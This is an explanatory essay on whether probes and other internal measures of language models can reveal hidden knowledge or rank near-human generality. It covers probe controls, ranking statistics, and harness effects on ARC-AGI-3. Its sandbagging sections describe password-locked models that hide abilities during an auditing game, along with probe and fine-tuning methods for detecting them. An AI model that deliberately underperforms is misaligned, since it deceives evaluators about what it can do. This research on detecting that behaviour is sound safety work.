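| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, answers | Qwen2.5-7B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, answers | Llama-3.1-8B, probe |
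|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |

The gap is about 20 points on TruthfulQA but almost zero on MMLU, so the probes found little unexpressed knowledge on ordinary exam questions.

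The large gaps may partly reflect what the probes learned about the benchmarks. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51%. A probe trained on such questions could learn that this option is often correct, regardless of the model's ability. Consistent with this, probes trained on one benchmark often gave little improvement on another, although some transferred between benchmarks that need similar skills.

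Park and colleagues also altered the activations so that the model's choice matched the probe's prediction. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to as much as 73.5%. But the intervention inserts the probe's prediction into the model, so it cannot show that the prediction came from the model's own knowledge. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without answer options, the same method raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

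On arithmetic, changing how the model was asked revealed far more ability than the probe did. Qwen chose the right option for 47.8% of the GSM8K problems, and the probe did only 2.5 percentage points better. When Qwen wrote its own answers, without options, it got 91.6% right, presumably because it could work through the problems in writing.

### Did the probe find the knowledge or learn the task?

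A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, as long as the activations identify the words in the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Since nothing about the language explains these tags, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They then calculated

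$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could learn almost any labelling. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether a probe relied on relevant structure or on accidental patterns.

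Selectivity reflects the model's representations as well as the probe's own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights.

The check is also less useful for whole questions than for words. Random tags test memorisation because the same words appear again in the test sentences. If every question appears only once, even a very powerful probe will score at chance on the control, because it cannot predict random answers to new questions. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each multiple-choice question a random letter from A to D. Subtracting the control accuracy in such a design does little more than subtract the 25% expected from guessing.

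A control that tests for a specific shortcut can be more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this shortcut, the control shuffled the outcomes among activations at the same position. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.26 and 0.28.

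When a probe is used to support a claim about hidden knowledge, the most relevant comparisons are with predictions from the text alone and from the model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made both comparisons in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures left out of the probe's training. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave 0.76, so the probe had learned more than surface cues.

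The model's output probabilities carried most of the same information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", and this difference had an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose the difference is around 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones. The model answers "yes" whenever the difference is above zero, so it would always answer "yes", but a threshold of 4 would separate the two groups. Correcting the threshold raised the real model's accuracy to 81% without using its internals. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mainly by shifting the differences so that they fell on both sides of zero.

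Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore already present in the model's output scores, and a misplaced threshold kept it out of the answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe beat the output scores by only 0.008. A misplaced threshold might also explain part of Park and colleagues' gap, for instance if Llama's threshold for picking the cautious option is too high. It cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result in the same way, because moving a threshold does not change how answers rank.

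### A game of hidden underperformance

Deliberate underperformance is harder to study, because evaluators rarely know what a model could have done. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by setting two teams against each other. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the input contained a password, so the organisers could confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were benign. Some models of both kinds had harmless quirks meant to cause false alarms. The blue team had to identify the underperforming models, with a small trusted model for comparison.

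In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It relied mostly on black-box methods (reading transcripts and trying different prompts) and classified only one model correctly. It rated all three benign models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. The one model it considered fit to deploy was underperforming, but its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. One benign model was a small Llama whose parameter count had been inflated with layers that do nothing. The team expected more from a model of that size, so its ordinary failures seemed suspicious.

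Probes did better. The blue team trained them on activations recorded while each model made true or false statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest. On many tests, the probes gave clearly higher scores to the underperforming model that the team had missed. But harmless quirks also raised the scores, and the probes did not help with the second underperforming model, which was weak on only one test. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

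In the second phase, with another 80 person-hours, the blue team could fine-tune each model on a correct solution to a test problem. Training on a single solution restored the missed model's performance, so the team now caught it. The team also cleared one benign model, but it lost confidence in its correct suspicion of the other underperforming model and finished with two of the five models judged correctly. It had run out of time to try the same training on that other model. Later analysis showed that the training would have raised the model's score by about 35 points on the test where it underperformed.

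Training also improved some benign models. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the trusted model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy one winning game. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. The size of the jump can also be misleading. Training raised the second underperforming model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

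The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate detection rates. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform, and a model that underperformed without being trained to might be easier or harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use training to remove possible underperformance without first trying to prove it exists.

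### A signal tied to its cause

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a more precise internal signal, but its range is narrow. They studied models that underperformed because of a prompt instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In each case, they subtracted the model's average activations when it underperformed from its average activations when it answered honestly. The difference gives a direction, and the position of a new activation along it indicates whether the model is underperforming.

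A direction fitted on school science questions also detected underperformance on questions about hazardous knowledge, with an AUROC of about 1.0. It failed when the underperformance had a different cause, with an average AUROC of 0.42 and individual runs ranging from 0.0 to 1.0. An evaluator would therefore need examples of honest and dishonest behaviour with the same cause, which are hard to get for an unfamiliar model.

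*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's score can reverse. In a simple game, models had to tell an ally the true value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted a probe only on conversations with allies, where the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to track either. In conversations with rivals, its predictions for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model were almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

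A model may therefore still represent the truth when a truth probe scores very low. However, the prompt stated the secret, so the second probe may only have detected a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples.

### From a low score to a limit on ability

Le and colleagues also used their direction to elicit hidden ability. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, setting the activations to their typical honest value recovered 94 to 101% of the lost accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. But in another kind of test model, neither method recovered much, although the ability was still present. An evaluator without the password could have concluded that the ability was missing.

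Let $A$ be the best a model can do on a kind of task, and let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be its scores under $k$ methods of elicitation that teach it nothing new. Guessing aside,

$$\max(s_1, \dots, s_k) \le A.$$

A new method can raise the left-hand side, but failed attempts never lower $A$. Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and colleagues that editing weights or activations gives upper-bound estimates of ability. These estimates are useful for judging what people with similar methods could get out of a model, but they don't guarantee that nobody could get more. Training complicates this further, because a model may learn part of the skill during elicitation.

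An evaluator would have to repeat this work for each kind of task to judge breadth. In Taylor and colleagues' study, training the broadly underperforming model on one task usually improved it on others, but such training did not help the model that underperformed on a single test.

Internals can help evaluators decide where to try harder to elicit an ability. If a well-controlled probe finds the right answers on a kind of task where the model scores at chance, the score is probably too low, and better prompts or some training are worth trying. If the probe finds nothing, the evaluator still can't conclude that the model lacks the ability. The answer may be encoded in a form that the probe can't detect, or, as with Qwen's arithmetic, the model may need to write out its working before its activations contain the answer.

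## Why is near-human generality hard to tell from weaker generality?

Researchers have to work out what level of ability a number from a probe or a spectrum represents. For weak models, they routinely do this by testing the models and fitting a curve that relates the number to the test scores. Near the human level, they have no agreed examples to fit the curve to.

### Calibrating without examples

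People disagree about which systems would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition is based on economic work. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval, a test of such work, so it is unclear whether the model meets OpenAI's definition.

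Even on a single test, the human level depends on which humans we choose. Vahdati and colleagues report that on the second version of ARC-AGI, the average test-taker scores 60% while expert panels solve every task. A system that scores 80% is therefore above the average test-taker but below an expert panel.

Comparing models with human brains doesn't solve the problem either. Nobody can read the strength of every connection in a living brain, and similarity between a model's activations and brain scans seems to track language skill more than general ability. More detailed brain readings might not help much anyway. Anyone with a model can record every number in it, yet *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than those researchers know about their models.

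The page attributes this difficulty partly to not knowing the right level of description. We explain how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds by describing its gears, not the quantum fields that also make it up. A measure that applied to both brains and language models would have to describe whatever corresponds to the gears, and nobody knows what that is in either.

Suppose people did agree on which models were near-human, and 3 out of 20 qualified. A statistic unrelated to ability would have one chance in 1,140 of ranking those three highest. But researchers can compute a great many statistics from the weights. If they tried 1,000 independent statistics, all unrelated to ability, they would have a 58% chance of finding at least one that ranked those three highest.

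Another option is to fit the curve to weaker models and extend it. If 20 models lie around a straight line, and a new model's internal measure is four standard deviations above their average, the textbook formula for the prediction error gives

$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{4^2}{20}} \approx 1.36$$

times the usual scatter, only a third more than for an average model. The formula assumes that the line stays straight, however. Effective rank falls, rises and falls again within a single training run, so this is a lot to assume.

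### The narrow-range problem

Even if researchers had a measure that correlated at 0.8 with ability across all models, it could be nearly useless for comparing the strongest ones, because their abilities differ so little.

Let $A$ be a model's ability, with a standard deviation $\sigma_A$ of 1 across all models. Let the internal measure be $M = A + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of ability, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. The correlation between the measure and ability is then

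$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}},$$

and setting it to 0.8 gives a noise level $\sigma_\varepsilon$ of 0.75.

Now pick two models at random. The difference in their abilities and the difference in their measures are also normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. After rescaling, we can write the first difference as $U$ and the second as $\rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. Seen from the origin, the point $(U,V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction. The measure orders the pair wrongly when the two differences have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The chance of a correct ordering is therefore

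$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{180^\circ}.$$

Among the strongest models, let ability vary only a fifth as much, with the same noise.

| Group | $\sigma_A$ | $\rho$ | $\arccos\rho$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1 | 0.80 | 36.9° | 80% |
| Strongest models | 0.2 | 0.26 | 75.1° | 58% |

Researchers would also find it hard to show that the measure did better than guessing, which would get 50%. For a conventional significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 20 independent pairs if the measure were 80% accurate, but about 280 if it were 58% accurate.

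There aren't many leading models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases in what it calls one of the busiest months yet. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. That leaves seven distinct models, enough for only three pairs that don't overlap.

The top models' scores seem to fall in a narrow range. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 in mid-November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model with public weights, scored 32.

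If the index's standard deviation across all models were 10 points, which is a plausible assumption, the noise in our measure would be equivalent to 7.5 points on the index. The measure would then rank Carbon above DeepSeek's model more than 99% of the time, but above Opus 5.5 only 54% of the time.

Behavioural tests also have trouble separating systems within a narrow range of ability, but test designers can reduce the problem by adding questions. Repeating an internal measurement doesn't help in the same way, because recomputing it on the same weights usually gives almost the same result. Its noise comes from real differences between models that are unrelated to ability, such as the batch size or weight decay used in training.

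It would take combining 25 such measures with independent errors to bring the correlation among the strongest models back to 0.8. Statistics computed from the same weights will probably share some of their errors. If the errors correlated at 0.5, combining even an unlimited number of measures would raise the correlation only to 0.35, and the share of model pairs ordered correctly to 61%.

### One set of weights, many scores

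ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the ARC puzzles, shows how much a model's ability can depend on the rest of the system. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal of each game by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long histories to make them fit, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six reasoning-effort settings.

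| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role, because a weaker model gains much less from similar software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, still far below Astra's score on the semi-private ones.

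OpenAI also explains why memory matters so much here. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects software built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers.

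ARC Prize calls the 99.9% result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not take it as proof of AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

We can write performance as $f(w, H, b, m)$, where $w$ is the weights, $H$ the harness, $b$ the reasoning budget and $m$ whatever the system has stored so far. An internal measure computed from $w$ alone has the same value for all twelve cells of the table. The scores in those cells run from 17.5% to 99.9%, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 41 percentage points for at least one of them.

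The system can also store skills. In a third set-up, with a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze game, it started with a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. By the end, part of its ability at that game was in files on a disk. Someone who inspected only the weights would miss this kind of learning, which many people regard as the mark of generality.

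Activations are better to study than weights because they change as notes and earlier reasoning enter the input. A researcher could record them early and late in a game and check whether the model's representation of the rules had improved. But the result would apply only to one system playing one game, and the researcher would need to repeat the test whenever the harness changed.

### Does "near-human" name a single level?

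A single scale from weak to strong also hides how uneven the best systems are. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall, but they rated it as bad at software engineering. With about 19 tasks per field, the standard error of a pass rate in one field could be as high as 12 percentage points, so a model's results in individual fields are uncertain.

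Zvi Mowshowitz describes a different kind of unevenness in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but it concerns a skill that most people have and few benchmarks test.

Consider an invented case with four fields, in which a human professional scores 70% in each.

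| | Mathematics | Law | Planning a house move | Understanding a vague request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| System A | 98% | 90% | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| System B | 68% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 70% |

Both systems match the professional on average, but System A is at least 18 points above or below the human level in every field. If a job needs all four skills in turn, and success at one doesn't affect the others, System A finishes it 18% of the time and the professional 24%. If the job is to prove theorems, the professional does far worse than System A.

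Calling System A near-human would lead people to both overestimate and underestimate it. A single number from an internal measure would do the same, no matter how accurate it was.

Some gaps in a model's profile come from the test rather than the model. OpenAI found Sol's first result on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8%, puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The harness partly explained the low score. A system with no breadth can also score well. Vahdati and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and reached 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI by repeatedly refining its answers.

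### A threshold or a slope?

The difficulty depends partly on how general ability grows. If it appears at a threshold, researchers could look for whatever a system gains at that point. If it grows gradually along many dimensions, there may be no single change that separates near-human generality from weaker generality.

Much of the threshold view's appeal comes from the human case. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet their descendants built moon rockets. Whatever made people good at simple problems also worked on very different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that generality comes in degrees, so they don't infer a sharp line from this. But they suspect that a mind can reuse some kinds of thinking almost anywhere, and acquiring the last few of these might open up many tasks at once.

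Results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to show a threshold. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games long before they could do so in as few actions as people. Instead, it found a "binary-like pattern" in which leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they grasp how a game works. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model "a meaningful step change".

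Different models' scores also fall into two groups. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models dated July to November 2026. Six scored above 96%, ten scored about 10% or less, and three scored in between. GPT-6's listed score is close to its Provider Adapter result, so some of the gap may come from differences between harnesses rather than between models.

A jump in scores doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose a game takes ten separate reasoning steps, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. The model then finishes the game with probability $p^{10}$.

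| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement from 80% to 99% would look like a breakthrough to anyone who saw only the right-hand column.

Krakauer, who sees generality as gradual and many-dimensional, suggests talking about the dimension of intelligence instead of a single general intelligence. Different animals and machines can then be competent in different regions of a large space. The line from weak to strong also comes partly from comparing old models with new ones, since later models are better at nearly everything.

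He also counts dimensions by applying the formula that Yadav used for representations to the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The eigenvalues he reports for four benchmarks give a count of about 1.2 for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and about 1.9 for those since September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is consistent with his view but only weak evidence for it.

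In principle, internals could help decide between the two views. If a threshold exists, researchers should find a mechanism that models above it use for many unrelated tasks and that is absent or idle in models below it. If progress is gradual, they should find many small improvements in separate mechanisms. A natural first step would be to compare a model that scores 3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one that scores 97%, but access to the stronger models is a problem.

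### Who can look inside the strongest models?

Most internal measures come from models much smaller than the leading ones. This table shows the largest model studied in some of the main lines of work.

| Internal measure | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Urdshals and colleagues |
| Probes for unexpressed knowledge | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Gekhman and colleagues |
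| Probes for which problems a model will solve | 32 billion | Zhang and colleagues |
| Circuits for arithmetic | About 70 billion | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Dimensions of reasoning sequences | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Anderson |
| Free energy of the final layer | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Wilson and colleagues |
| Shared workspace | Claude Sonnet 4.5, undisclosed | Gurnee and colleagues |

Only the free-energy study used its measure to rank large models by performance on a broad benchmark, and it covered six models from one family. The model in the workspace study was by far the strongest of its time among those in the table, and the study's authors work for the company that made the model.

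Methods for examining internals can scale to large models. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features (patterns of activation that match recognisable concepts) from models with billions of parameters. But they warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

The achievements so far also tend to be about particular behaviours. In a demonstration that Yudkowsky and Soares admire, the research lab Transluce examined why an 8-billion-parameter Llama model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the network were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9, and when the team suppressed the parts associated with them, the model answered correctly. This clever repair fixed one mistake but doesn't show how able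 the model is in general.

All eight November releases that TecAdmin lists have closed weights, so outsiders can use them only through an API, which takes text or images and returns the model's output. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes, and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon first to people who defend computer systems. Customers cannot switch off Fable 5.2's reasoning, so they can't repeat the "none" row of ARC Prize's table with it.

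Outside researchers can therefore study internals freely only in weaker systems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 27 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, and the version released in October scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Other open models may be closer to the leaders. Even so, outside researchers would have to extrapolate any measure they fit to open models beyond the range of those models, and they could not check the result.

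ARC Prize was in a similar position with Astra. The Provider Adapter preserved the reasoning that made such a difference to the score, but in a form that ARC Prize could not read. Gary Marcus, a sceptical cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, regrets this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He was impressed that Astra builds such models, but he thinks the key question is how robustly it can do so. Without a clearer idea of what is inside, he feels less sure of what the system can and cannot do.

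### An experiment with two candidates

Two models on ARC Prize's results page show what an internal measure would have to achieve.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The two models score almost the same on the first two tests. Could someone who had seen only those scores and the models' internals have predicted the third column?

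An experiment could test this on new tasks. The organisers would first fix every part of both systems, including the reasoning budget, the memory rules and a shared harness. They would then run each system twice, once keeping its memory between attempts and once erasing it, to see how much of any difference came from learning during use.

After both models had finished training, a separate team would write perhaps 40 families of tasks with unfamiliar rules. Each system would attempt every family with no practice, then again after one, two, four and eight practice rounds. Human volunteers would do the same, because without their results we couldn't tell whether either system is near-human. The two systems might score the same at first and differ only after practice, as Alice and Beth would in a new town.

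Before any of this, two rival groups would submit predictions of the results. One would have full access to the weights and activations, but would know the new tasks only from a description of each family. The other would predict from published scores, training compute and the models' output probabilities.

If one system is better at nearly everything, a group could get all 40 families right by naming that system every time. So the groups should predict where its lead will be larger than its median lead and where it will be smaller. A group that guessed would get about 20 right, and would get 30 or more only about once in 900 tries. If the group with access to the internals got 30 right and the rival group got 31, that access would not have improved the predictions.

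The first group should also name the mechanism it believes gives the better system its advantage. The organisers would damage that mechanism and, for comparison, do equal damage elsewhere in the same model. If the group is right, damaging the mechanism should make the system learn more slowly in many of the 40 families, but it should still write fluently and remember facts. If the system gets worse at everything, the model may just need that mechanism to work at all.

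One such comparison could show that internals were informative about these two systems, but validating a general measure would take many more pairs, and far more if the candidates were as close as the leaders of November 2026. Rival developers would also have to give the same group of outsiders access to their models, or run that half of the experiment themselves.
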